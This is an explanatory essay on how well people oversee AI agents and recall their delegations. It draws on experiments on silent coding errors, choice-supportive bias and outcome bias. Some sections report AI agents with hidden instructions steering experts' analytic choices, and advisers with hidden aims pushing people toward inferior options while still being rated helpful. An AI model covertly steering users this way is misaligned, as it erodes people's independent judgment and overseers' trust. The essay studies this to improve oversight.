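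Participants relied on the required test alone in only six of the 71 tasks. The most common shortfall came at the next step. In 23 tasks, participants did extra checking but kept it generic, for instance by rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. One participant, referring to their own test cases and the required check, explained that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct".

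In five other tasks, participants tested a sensible risk that was unrelated to the actual error. In another five, they produced output that exposed the error but did not recognize what it meant. In four, they understood the problem but failed to fix it. Two participants resolved the error in other ways, such as reading the code directly.

Someone who had done any of this could truthfully say that they had checked the agent's work. An honest "yes" to "Did you do any checking beyond the required test?" would have had a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.16, because nearly everyone who missed the error could also have said yes. Evidence that the person had exposed the error is much stronger, with a likelihood ratio of about 4.4. Participants produced such evidence in 26 of the 28 tasks they resolved and 9 of the 43 they did not.

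The improvement in the second round fits this account. Participants did extra checking about as often as before, but more of it was relevant and they understood more of what they found. But the difference between rounds was statistically clear only for recognising and resolving errors. Sorting the attempts into stages also took some judgement, and a second researcher who independently coded about a quarter of the data agreed with the first 75 per cent of the time.

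### Feeling thorough

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were a better indicator of whether they had caught the silent error than their ratings of confidence. Thoroughness ratings averaged 4.14 out of 5 on tasks where participants caught the error and 3.49 on tasks where they missed it.

Those averages combine ratings from different people, some of whom may rate themselves more generously than others. Dissanayake and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 16 participants who had caught one silent error and missed the other. These participants rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught the error. Ten gave that task the higher rating, four rated both tasks the same, and one gave it the lower rating.

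Participants also tended to rate themselves as more thorough on tasks where they spent more time, or ran the code more often, than was usual for them. But participants who generally gave high ratings did not reliably spend more time or run more tests than those who gave low ones. A 4 from one person can mean the same amount of checking as a 3 from another. An employer could therefore learn something when a programmer reports being less thorough than usual, but would learn very little from ranking programmers by their average rating.

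Thoroughness may be easier to judge than confidence partly because people remember what they have just done, whereas confidence requires a guess about errors they have not seen. Some people also know when they are not checking. In interviews before the experiment, one user said of accepting AI output without evaluating it, "I know I am doing it. I know it is not good". Another said they might not notice they were doing this when very busy, and a third realised only when the AI cited a nonexistent article.

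However, thoroughness ratings and detection may be linked partly because participants who find an error rate their checking more highly, having seen that it worked. The ratings would then reflect the discovery more than the care that led to it. This would make them less useful in the cases that matter most, where nobody has found an error and it is unclear whether there was one to find.

Time on the task separated successes from failures more clearly than confidence did. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone on repairing the code. Participants who succeeded also spent 62 per cent of their time not typing, compared with 43 per cent for those who failed, which may mean that they were reading or thinking. Typing speed and cursor distance made no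 difference, so a log that shows a lot of activity is not evidence of careful review.

The researchers also fitted participants with smart glasses that tracked their eyes and a watch that recorded heart and breathing signals. Neither device reliably showed whether someone would catch the error. Across all participants, those who resolved an error had shifted their gaze less often. But among the 16 people who caught one error and missed the other, the rate at which their eyes settled on new points was higher in the task where they caught the error. The heart and breathing measures did not differ between caught and missed errors.

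### Vigilance after a visible failure

Several participants said that seeing the agent fail, or learning that they had missed something, made them check later work more carefully. Overall, participants were no better at catching silent errors after a visible failure than before one, though timing seemed to matter. They resolved 12 of 24 silent errors that came in the task right after the visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had first completed a task in which the agent's code was correct.

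If this pattern is real, a single success is enough to undo the extra care that a failure prompts. Most of a reliable agent's errors would follow a success, so its users would be least watchful when most errors occur. They could sincerely report having become more careful even though that extra care had already faded.

The evidence for such a rapid decline is thin. Only six people contributed to the group with an intervening success, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result "suggestive rather than conclusive". The difference remained after they adjusted for task difficulty, but one or two more successes in the smaller group would have changed the result considerably.

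### Belief in one's own skill

How well people's ratings of their own ability predict their oversight seems to depend on which ability they rate. In the coding experiment, self-rated skill in Python predicted detection. The six beginners resolved 17 per cent of the silent errors, the 23 intermediate programmers 39 per cent and the seven advanced programmers 57 per cent. Beginners had more reason to doubt their results, but they were not correspondingly less confident in them. People who often delegated work to AI agents were not detectably better at catching the errors than people who seldom did.

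Kaufman and colleagues found no sign that programming experience, Python expertise or AI use predicted how well people judged assertions. This is compatible with the coding experiment's result if skill helps people construct a test, as that experiment required, more than it helps them read an unfamiliar line of logic. Chance could also explain the difference, since the coding experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

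In both experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, participants who claimed more technical understanding of AI tended to overestimate their scores by more. The correlations were small, at about 0.2, and participants rated their own understanding. Still, these results don't support an employer letting the staff with the most technical knowledge of AI certify their own work.

People's estimates of their own scores also did little to identify the weakest performers. In the first of those experiments, the lowest-scoring group answered 10.8 questions correctly on average but estimated 15.3, while the highest-scoring group answered 16 correctly and estimated 17.7. The two groups' estimates differed by little more than two points, although their actual scores differed by about five.

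Self-monitoring may be the hardest ability to report on, because people need it to judge whether they have it. Double (2025), in *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false*, tested this with 179 people. They solved abstract puzzles and judged which of two boxes contained more dots, and many of them rated their confidence in each answer on both tasks. About four weeks later, they said how far they agreed with eight statements, such as "I tend to be accurate in my self-assessments". On many of the measures, people who claimed to monitor themselves well had confidence ratings that were worse at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones. They also tended to be more confident and to perform worse on the tasks.

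Earlier research found slightly more support for such questionnaires. Double cites a meta-analysis of 23 studies that found an average correlation of 0.22 between what people said about their self-monitoring and how they actually did, though the studies measured it in many different ways. Asking users whether they are good at noticing when an agent has gone wrong is more like Double's questionnaire than like asking how much Python they know. Even with a correlation of 0.22, their answers would account for only about 5 per cent of the variation between people.

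## Choice-supportive bias and the memory of delegating

In an annual survey, users have to recall an agent they may have picked months ago, the permissions they gave it and the many results they approved. Choice-supportive bias could make those memories too favourable to the agent, even if everyone answers honestly.

Psychologists have good evidence for choice-supportive bias in other kinds of choice, but applying it to memories of delegating to AI agents is mostly extrapolation. In the most relevant trial with an agent, experts remembered most of their decisions accurately, but their explanations gave little sign of how much the agent had influenced them.

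### Good features move to the chosen option

Mather, Shafir and Johnson (2000), in *Misremembrance of Options Past*, asked people to choose between hypothetical options, such as two job candidates, that each had good and bad features. Participants later saw the features again, mixed with new ones, and said whether each belonged to the option they had chosen, belonged to the one they had rejected, or was new. They tended to attribute good features to the chosen option and bad features to the rejected one, both when they were correct and when they were mistaken.

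Suppose a programmer compares two coding agents. Agent A is fast and writes clear summaries, but it is expensive and edits unrelated files. Agent B writes its own tests and asks before deleting anything, but it is slow and has confusing menus. The programmer chooses Agent A. Three months later, the programmer remembers Agent A as the one that asks before deleting and Agent B as the one that edits unrelated files.

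A simple score for this kind of error is:

bias = (good features credited to the chosen option + bad features credited to the rejected one) − (bad features credited to the chosen option + good features credited to the rejected one)

An accurate memory of these two agents scores (2 + 2) − (2 + 2) = 0. The programmer's memory scores (3 + 3) − (1 + 1) = 4, out of a possible 8. The programmer attributes only two of the eight features to the wrong agent, but one of them is a safeguard that Agent A lacks. Someone who believes that an agent asks before deleting files has less reason to watch it.

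In *Choice-Supportive Misremembering*, Lind, Visentini and colleagues (2017) call this kind of error misattribution and distinguish it from three others. The first is fact distortion, in which the programmer remembers the right feature with the wrong value, such as a 5 per cent failure rate for Agent A in its trial tasks when the rate was 10 per cent. The second is selective forgetting, in which the programmer forgets Agent A's faults sooner than its merits. The third is false memory, in which the programmer remembers a merit that neither agent had.

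People can show the bias even when their memory is generally good. In this line of research, people tested two days after choosing still recognised features with about 86 per cent accuracy. Longer delays seem to increase false memories, but the evidence is mixed on whether they increase the bias itself.

### How a guess comes to feel like a memory

The usual explanation comes from *Source Monitoring* (1993), an earlier paper by Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay. On this account, a memory carries no label showing where it came from, so people infer its origin from its qualities, such as how vivid it is and what other details come to mind with it, and from what seems plausible.

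When the programmer first compares the agents, they learn that Agent B asks before deleting files. Their memory of which agent had this feature is weaker than their memory of the feature itself, and it fades sooner. Months later, they recognize the feature, but it no longer reminds them of Agent B. They fall back on a general belief: "I chose Agent A, and I wouldn't have chosen a careless agent." Asking before deleting fits that belief, so they attribute it to Agent A. They feel they are remembering this and don't notice that they have guessed.

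If this is right, the bias should depend on what people believe they chose. Henkel and Mather (2007) tested this in *Memory Attributions for Choices*. Participants made several hypothetical choices, such as one between two used cars, and returned a week later. The researchers then reminded them which options they had chosen, but some reminders were false. Participants' memories favoured whichever option the researchers said they had chosen.

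The account also implies that the bias should disappear when people know they had no say. *Remembering Chosen and Assigned Options* (Mather, Shafir and Johnson, 2003) found no such bias for options assigned to participants, and random selection did not produce it in later experiments either. But people did tend to show the bias when someone else had chosen in their best interest, presumably because they could still assume there were good reasons for the choice.

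Older adults show the bias more than younger ones, and people who do well on tests of planning and mental control show it less. Both findings fit the source-monitoring account, since older adults are less likely to remember the context in which they learned something and so rely more on what seems plausible.

### Dissonance, confirmation bias and choice blindness

A user can also come to think too highly of an agent without misremembering anything about it. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. The programmer who rejected Agent B knows that it writes its own tests, which conflicts with the decision to reject it. They can ease the discomfort by deciding that such tests are not very useful. Their attitude has then changed, but they still remember correctly which agent writes the tests.

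In *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?*, Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues (2001) tried to separate attitude from memory by asking people with amnesia to choose between art prints. The participants remembered little of their choices but still seemed to like the chosen prints more afterwards. This suggests that attitudes can shift without a distorted memory, though other psychologists later criticised the method.

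Confirmation bias affects how people seek and interpret evidence. A programmer who already thinks Agent A is careful may assume an odd change to a file was deliberate and not look into it. An employee who didn't choose Agent A, but was given it by their company, could also come to believe it is careful and make the same mistake.

Choice blindness is a failure to notice that the outcome is not what one chose. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of faces and asked them to pick the more attractive face from each pair. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 13 per cent of these trials. Many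 of those who did not notice explained their "choice" by pointing to features that only the rejected face had.

Something similar could happen if a user approves an agent's plan, the agent does something else, and the user then explains why the result was what they wanted. But participants in the experiment had little at stake and no reason to expect a trick, whereas a user may be able to check the result against a saved copy of the approved plan.

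### The objection to free-choice experiments

Much of the evidence that choosing an option makes people like it more comes from the free-choice method, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. Participants rate several items, choose between two of them and then rate them all again. The chosen item's rating typically rises and the rejected item's falls. Researchers call the combined change the "spread" and long treated it as a sign that the choice had changed people's attitudes.

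Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that a spread can appear even if nobody's attitude has changed. A rating is an imprecise measure of how much someone likes an item, and the choice provides further information about the same thing. Suppose the programmer's real liking is 7.4 for Agent A and 6.6 for Agent B, but they happen to rate both at 7. Asked to choose, they will probably pick Agent A because they do prefer it. If their second ratings are closer to the truth, at 7.4 and 6.6, then:

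spread = (7.4 − 7) + (7 − 6.6) = 0.8

The spread is 0.8 points, but the programmer's liking for both agents has been the same throughout.

Chen and Risen demonstrated the problem by asking people to rate items twice before choosing between them. The ratings still moved apart in the direction of the later choice. The choice came after both ratings and could not have changed them, so at least part of the traditional effect must come from the method.

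Later researchers used this reversed order as a control group and checked whether the spread was larger when people chose after the first rating and before the second. Others made sure that the choice could not reflect any existing preference. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* (2010), Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan told people they were choosing between holiday destinations flashed on a screen too briefly to see, but the screen showed no destinations. Participants afterwards gave higher ratings to the places they believed they had chosen, but not to places a computer had chosen for them.

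*Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies that avoided the problem. The average effect was about 0.40 standard deviations, between small and medium by the usual convention. Choosing does seem to change how much people like things, though by less than the older experiments suggested.

Chen and Risen's objection applies less to memory experiments, because the researchers know which features belonged to which option and can mark each answer right or wrong. But people might choose an option because its good features caught their attention, and then remember those features better for the same reason. Greater attention at the time of choosing cannot easily explain Henkel and Mather's results, in which false reminders led participants' memories to favour options they had rejected.

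The objection also matters for companies that survey their staff. If employees rate two agents, pick one and rate both again a year later, they may rate the one they picked higher than before. This could mean that the agent is good, that choosing it made them like it more, or that their first ratings were imprecise.

### What this means for delegation

A person who delegates makes several kinds of choice, and the bias could affect the memory of each.

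| Choice | Alternatives | What a biased memory might sound like | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Rival agents, or doing the work oneself | "It always asked before deleting files" | The employer may have assigned the agent |
| Its permissions | Letting it act alone, or requiring confirmation | "I only let it touch the test files" | The user may have accepted the default settings without comparing them |
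| Each approval | Accepting the work, checking further or sending it back | "I read the changes before I accepted them" | The user may not remember the approval at all |

The bias seems most likely to affect how users remember choosing an agent, because that choice most resembles the ones in the experiments. A user who compared two agents learned good and bad features of each and could later misremember which agent had which. Approvals resemble the experiments less because the alternative to accepting a result is often just more checking, which has no list of features to misremember. A user who has approved hundreds of results may instead reconstruct a typical approval from their idea of how they themselves work, which could also make their answer too favourable.

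Judging by the experiments with assigned options, employees who use whatever agent their company supplies should show little or no choice-supportive bias towards it. But the agent also makes many choices for the user, such as which method or source to use. People can show the bias for choices that others make in their interest, so users might remember the agent's choices too favourably. Nobody appears to have tested this, or to have had people choose between AI agents and later checked their memory of the agents' features.

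In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), Zindulka, Goller and colleagues tested one step of the source-monitoring account on work done with AI. They had 184 people come up with ideas and develop them in writing, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, participants had to say which ideas and texts they had produced with the chatbot. They were less accurate about work that had involved AI, and least accurate when they had used it for only the idea or only the writing. People can therefore lose track of what AI contributed, and work with agents is often mixed in this way. The study does not show that these mistakes favour the options people chose.

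An agent's summary may also alter what a user remembers. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes an experiment by Sim, Eiger and Kohno with two nearly identical 25-second animations of a car hitting a pedestrian. The researchers asked two consumer AI systems for factual summaries, and 19 of the 20 summaries left out the collision. After people watched an animation and read a summary with a wrong detail, their memory of the event shifted towards the summary. A user who watched an agent work and then read its inaccurate report might misremember the work too. Many users never watch the work, so they may have only the report to remember.

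People can also misjudge a past delegation when they had no choice of agent. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which AI agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. The researchers ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, they randomly gave some participants a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, without telling them. Items that both models sold fetched $3.64 more on average when Opus sold them, and Opus users completed about two more deals each.

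Participants then saw the results of all four versions. They rated the fairness of individual deals almost identically for both models, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. This was a small pilot with volunteers from the company that makes the models. Because the researchers assigned the models at random and in secret, choice-supportive bias probably doesn't explain why people failed to notice the difference. They may have had no good way to know what a better negotiator would have achieved.

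### An agent that took sides

The most detailed evidence about experts and agents comes from a trial that Anthropic published in October 2026. Anthropic's summary, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), begins with the common assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested this by asking 50 practitioners of causal inference, the study of what causes what, to analyse data with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

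Participants had to estimate how much a voluntary advice service had helped farms in a fictional cooperative, and then recommend expanding the service or ending it. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3 to 4 per cent but had not said how to measure productivity. The analysis involved four decisions with two defensible options each. Each decision could move the estimate by several percentage points, according to *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Together, the decisions could easily determine whether the service appeared to meet the board's target.

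For each decision, a virtual coin flip determined which option the participant's agent would favour. The agent received this "lean" in hidden instructions, which told it to argue for the option honestly, without inventing data or hiding unfavourable results. The agent could abandon the lean if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants did not know that the researchers had assigned the agent's opinions.

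| Decision | Options | Participants who followed the agent's lean |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | Count every farm equally, or give more weight to farms that produce more | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences), or compare levels directly and adjust for other differences | 82% |
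| Farms covered | Only farms that enrolled, or the whole membership | 81% |

Overall, participants went with the agent's lean 86 per cent of the time. If the agent had no influence, the coin flips would have matched their choices about half the time. Some of the 86 per cent must therefore be coincidence, and the random assignment makes it possible to estimate how much. Suppose that a share s of the decisions depended on the lean, and that in the rest the participant would have chosen the same option whatever the agent said. Half of those other decisions would match the lean by luck, so:

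s + (1 − s) ÷ 2 = 0.86, which gives s = 0.72

This agrees with Herdagdelen and colleagues' main estimate that the agent's lean shifted the probability of choosing an option by 72 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 60 to 83). On these assumptions, about five in six of the decisions that matched the agent's lean would have gone the other way if the coin had landed differently.

On 77 per cent of decisions, the agent gave its view before the participant had taken a position, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article about the trial. On 39 per cent, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

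Participants who already had an opinion often gave it up when the agent disagreed. In the 38 cases where a participant stated a preference before the agent did, they switched 60 per cent of the time if the agent disagreed and 6 per cent if it agreed. One participant spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan, and the agent then argued against two of the plan's main choices. 新智元 quotes the participant's reply: "Okay, let use you recomendation".

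The agent also had a randomly assigned lean on the final recommendation, but this had less effect. It raised the share of participants who recommended expanding the service by 17 percentage points, which could be chance (p = 0.069). By then, the earlier decisions had largely determined the answer. In an exploratory analysis, predictions based only on the four assigned leans were correct for 82 per cent of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one. Someone who reviewed only the final recommendation would have missed most of the agent's influence.

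### Accurate memories, incomplete explanations

After the task, participants answered questions about each decision without rereading their conversation with the agent. They remembered most of their decisions accurately. Fifty-two per cent rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When participants explained their choices, 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer.

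Participants accurately recalled which method they had used and could give a reasonable argument for it, which is hard to reconcile with 新智元's description of this as "memory tampering". If choice-supportive bias or another memory failure were the main problem, they should often have been wrong about what they decided. When explaining their choice, they didn't mention where the argument came from, or that they would probably have made the opposite choice if the agent had argued for it.

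The trial did not measure choice-supportive bias directly, since nobody tested whether participants remembered the rejected methods as worse than they were. Some may also have forgotten that an argument came from the agent, as Zindulka and colleagues' participants forgot which ideas they had produced with AI. Others may have remembered but seen no reason to mention it. When someone asks why an analyst chose a method, "because it accounts for lasting differences between farms" is a more natural answer than "because the agent suggested it".

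The ownership ratings are also less damning than they look. The analysts had made the recommendation and put their names to it, yet almost half did not say it was mostly their own. "More mine than the agent's" can also mean that they take responsibility for the recommendation, even if the agent influenced it heavily.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often cannot observe what caused their own judgements. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent of shoppers chose the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, almost everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices using plausible theories about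 why someone would make them.

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, object that position may have affected the shoppers' choices only indirectly. Shoppers probably examined the stockings in order and compared each pair with the best so far, so a shopper who said that the last pair felt smoother may have correctly reported the immediate reason for the choice. Likewise, an argument about lasting differences between farms may really have convinced the analysts, even though they heard it only because of a coin flip.

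A sincere and sensible explanation is weak evidence that a decision was independent. Both options were defensible, so the agent could find a good argument for either one. An analyst whose agent leaned the other way would probably have repeated an equally good argument for the other option. No analyst could have noticed this by introspection, because discovering it requires comparing analysts whose agents leaned in different directions.

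Expertise does not reliably make people more aware of such influence. In an experiment described in The Transmitter, researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated asking prices. The prices swayed both groups equally, but the students admitted this and the estate agents mostly denied it. In the Anthropic trial, experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). Confidence was also a poor indicator of this influence. Participants who followed the agent on all four decisions rated their confidence in the recommendation at 71 out of 100 on average, and those who departed from it at least once rated theirs at 73.

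People also report favourably on advisers that push them towards bad options. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about financial or emotional decisions. Some advisers had a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option, and they raised the odds that people would prefer it roughly five- to eightfold. In the financial decisions, 86.8 per cent of participants called one of these advisers helpful, and 78.9 per cent said the same of a version that also used established persuasion techniques, compared with 97.5 per cent for the neutral adviser. Participants were therefore only about 1.1 to 1.2 times as likely to call an adviser helpful if it was neutral as if it was working against them.

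### How far the trial's results extend

Neither option in the Anthropic trial was wrong, so the results show how much experts deferred to the agent but are weak evidence of whether they would have caught an error. Working with the agent may have improved their analyses. 新智元 and IT之家 report that 6 of the 11 analysts who worked without AI made serious mistakes in their methods or code, compared with 3 of the 50 who used the agent. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. But according to 新智元, the 11 had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed in skill or in how they worked.

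The trial had other limits. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. They used a single task with synthetic data, in a field that was new to the participants. Nearly a third of the participants had at most two years' experience of analysis. Most importantly, the researchers had told the agent to take a side, and an ordinary agent might do so less insistently.

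Ordinary agents still have preferences, though. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned lean, it picked the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. If analysts at many organisations used it, they could reach similar conclusions because the agent tends to make the same choices, even though each analyst sincerely reported an independent judgement. A manager could then mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

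Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could present the best case for each option or ask for the user's view first. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, proposes standing instructions that make the agent point out each judgement call and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Asking for the user's view first may not be enough, since participants who had stated a preference still gave it up 60 per cent of the time when the agent disagreed. Asking would at least leave a record of the user's original view, so that nobody had to rely on the user's memory of it.

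## Outcome bias: judging a delegation by how it turned out

A user who remembers a delegation perfectly can still misjudge it because of outcome bias, the tendency to give a result too much weight when judging the decision that led to it. A programmer who accepts a billing function without reading it may sincerely report having delegated the task well because the function turned out to be correct. Users' reports therefore depend partly on luck, and with a mostly reliable agent, even careless delegation usually turns out well.

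### The same decision with a different ending

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave people descriptions of identical decisions with different outcomes. In one case, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The operation succeeds in one version, and the man dies in the other. Twenty students read both versions, separated by other cases, and rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Baron and Hershey reminded them to judge the quality of the thinking behind the decision.

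A later experiment used gambles to rule out the suspicion that the decider knew more than the raters. In one gamble, a man can take $200 or an 80 per cent chance of $300. The researchers told the 40 raters that a fair roulette wheel settled the result and that the man had no more relevant information than they did. Ratings ran from −30 to 30.

| Decision | Scale | Average rating after a good result | Average rating after a bad result |
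|---|---|---|---|
| Physician chooses heart surgery | −3 to 3 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Patient chooses heart surgery | −3 to 3 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Physician chooses liver surgery | −3 to 3 | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| Patient chooses liver surgery | −3 to 3 | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200 | −30 to 30 | 7.5 | −6.5 |
| 50% chance of $200 over a certain $100 | −30 to 30 | 3.0 | −8.9 |

Even the outcome of the option the man rejected affected the ratings. When he took the certain $200, raters gave his choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

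The bias did not appear in every judgement. In the first experiment, students rated the success higher in 44 per cent of matched pairs, the failure higher in 9 per cent, and the two equally in the rest. Many said they remembered an earlier answer and repeated it.

People seem only partly aware of the bias. The researchers asked eight of the students whether the result ought to affect their ratings, and seven said no. Four of the eight said it had not affected their ratings, but all four had rated the successes higher on average. So asking users to ignore the result when they rate their own oversight may not work.

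In another experiment, which comes closer to delegation, Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was choosing between two decks of cards for both of them. Each would win $20 if the card drawn was red. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the proportion in the other. The classmate tried each deck once, and either won both times or lost both times. Of the 56 students who read about wins, 18 became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and one became less willing. Of the 55 who read about losses, five became more willing and 20 became less willing.

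In one version, the classmate drew a black card from the unknown deck and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching was sensible because the black card suggested that the unknown deck had fewer red cards. A classmate who drew a red card from the unknown deck had a reason to stay with it, but switched anyway. Students still became more willing to delegate to the classmate who won and less willing to do so to the one who lost.

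### The 2023 replication

Twenty students is a small sample. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people online after preregistering their hypotheses and analysis plan. Each participant read only one version, so nobody could copy an earlier answer. On average, participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, and the patient's decision 1.76 and 0.90. The standardised differences were 1.10 and 0.77, which are roughly large by the usual convention.

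These effects are bigger than the original ones for the same case. This may be because the design changed or because the single scenario used happens to produce a strong reaction.

Most participants in the replication thought the result should count, unlike most of the students Baron and Hershey asked. Their average agreement was above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Only 44 people said it should not, and they showed the bias too: their ratings averaged 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a death. Everyone else's ratings may reflect a considered view that good decisions are the ones that work, as well as an unnoticed error. An employer who asks "Did you oversee the agent well?" will presumably hear from many people who hold that view.

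Neither study included people who never learned the result, so the experiments can't show whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both.

### Hindsight bias

Outcome bias is easy to confuse with hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable a result was after learning it. Baron and Hershey describe a 1975 demonstration of hindsight bias in which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff told people how a situation had ended and asked what probability others would have given that ending without knowing it. Their answers were higher than the probabilities that people who didn't know the ending actually gave.

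Suppose an agent asks to delete a folder of old files, and the user knows that about one such folder in 50 is still in use. The user approves, and the folder turns out to be in use. A user with hindsight bias says, "There was always a good chance that something needed that folder." A user with outcome bias says, "I know the chance was only one in 50, but approving it was still a bad decision."

Hindsight bias and outcome bias can occur together, but they need different remedies. Writing down the odds beforehand protects against hindsight bias, because the user can look up what they believed. It does much less against outcome bias, since Baron and Hershey's raters were given the odds and still rated decisions lower when they turned out badly.

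### When a result is good evidence

Baron and Hershey accept that people can be right to judge decisions by their results. They point out that a result can suggest what the decider knew and show how often decisions of that kind go wrong. A manager rarely knows everything an employee knew, so a string of disasters is a good reason to suspect poor judgement. After a space-shuttle accident, it is reasonable to start by suspecting that someone decided badly.

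A judge can rationally use the result to learn something new about the decision or the risk. Outcome bias is giving the result more weight than it deserves, or counting it at all when the judge already had that information.

How much weight an outcome deserves as evidence of careful oversight depends on how rare failures are. Suppose a manager can't see how closely employees check an agent's work. Careful employees let a harmful error through in one task in 1,000, and careless ones in one task in 100. A task then ends without harm 99.9 per cent of the time with a careful employee and 99 per cent of the time with a careless one, a likelihood ratio of only 1.009, so the manager can learn almost nothing from one success. A failure is some evidence of carelessness, because it is ten times as likely with a careless employee.

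Now suppose employees rate their own oversight once they know the result. Whether or not they checked carefully, 90 per cent say their oversight went well after a harmless task and 40 per cent after a harmful one. Careful employees will then give a good report 89.95 per cent of the time and careless ones 89.5 per cent, a ratio of about 1.005. The report is therefore nearly worthless as evidence of care, even though the result strongly affects it.

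The objection is weaker when users judge themselves. A programmer already knows whether they read a function before accepting it, and seeing the function work later adds nothing to that. The programmer can still learn something about the agent from the success, and so about how much checking the next task needs.

### Two hundred approvals

Many agents ask permission for small actions, such as editing a file or running a command. Suppose a user approves 200 of these requests without reading any of them, and each action has the same independent chance p of causing harm. Then:

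chance of seeing no harm = (1 − p)²⁰⁰

| Chance of harm per action | Chance of no harm in 200 actions | Users out of 1,000 who see no harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 82% | 819 |
| 0.5% | 37% | 367 |
| 1% | 13% | 134 |
| 1.5% | 5% | 49 |

Even with the 1 per cent agent, 134 users in 1,000 could truthfully say that they approved everything unread and nothing went wrong, and most users could with the 0.1 per cent agent.

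These users' experience is evidence about the agent, since a run of 200 harmless actions is about six times as probable at a harm rate of 0.1 per cent as at 1 per cent. But it is not evidence that they would have caught an error, because none of them was looking for one.

Approving requests without reading them can be a poor decision even when most people who do it come to no harm. Suppose a harmful action takes 40 hours to fix, reading a request takes 30 seconds, and 0.1 per cent of requests are harmful. Each unread approval then leads to an average of 2.4 minutes of repairs, so reading saves time overall if it catches more than about a fifth of the harmful actions. If it would catch half of them, users who don't read lose time on average, but 82 per cent of them will get through 200 approvals without a harmful action.

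These figures assume that users notice all the harm the agent causes. If the agent causes harm in 1 per cent of actions and users notice only a fifth of those cases, they see harm in 0.2 per cent of actions. About 67 per cent of users will then report a clean record, instead of 13 per cent.

### The rule of three

A user with a clean record may ask how high the harm rate could still be. The usual answer is the highest rate at which a record this clean would have at least a 5 per cent chance of occurring. For n independent cases, that means solving:

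(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 200 harmless actions, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate of harm is 3 ÷ 200, or 1.5 per cent, so the record is compatible with an agent that does harm about once in every 67 actions. Lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 harmless actions.

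The actual rate may well be far below the limit. Although 200 successes establish little by themselves, someone with other good evidence, such as a large test by the agent's developer, can reasonably believe the agent is safe.

It also requires independent cases, but an agent's actions often come in batches. If the 200 approvals were ten batches of 20 almost identical edits, and each batch would succeed or fail as a whole, the user has only ten independent cases. The exact limit is then about 26 per cent per batch. A record of harmless file edits is also weak evidence about the first request to delete a database.

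### Near-misses

Some of the actions in such a record may have been harmless only by luck. Suppose the user approves a deletion that would have destroyed the only copy of a folder, but the command fails because the drive is disconnected. If the user counts this as another success, the record still shows no harm in 200 actions and the upper limit stays at 1.5 per cent. If they count it as a harmful action stopped by chance, the limit rises to about 2.4 per cent. The near-miss should make the user more cautious than an uneventful record would.

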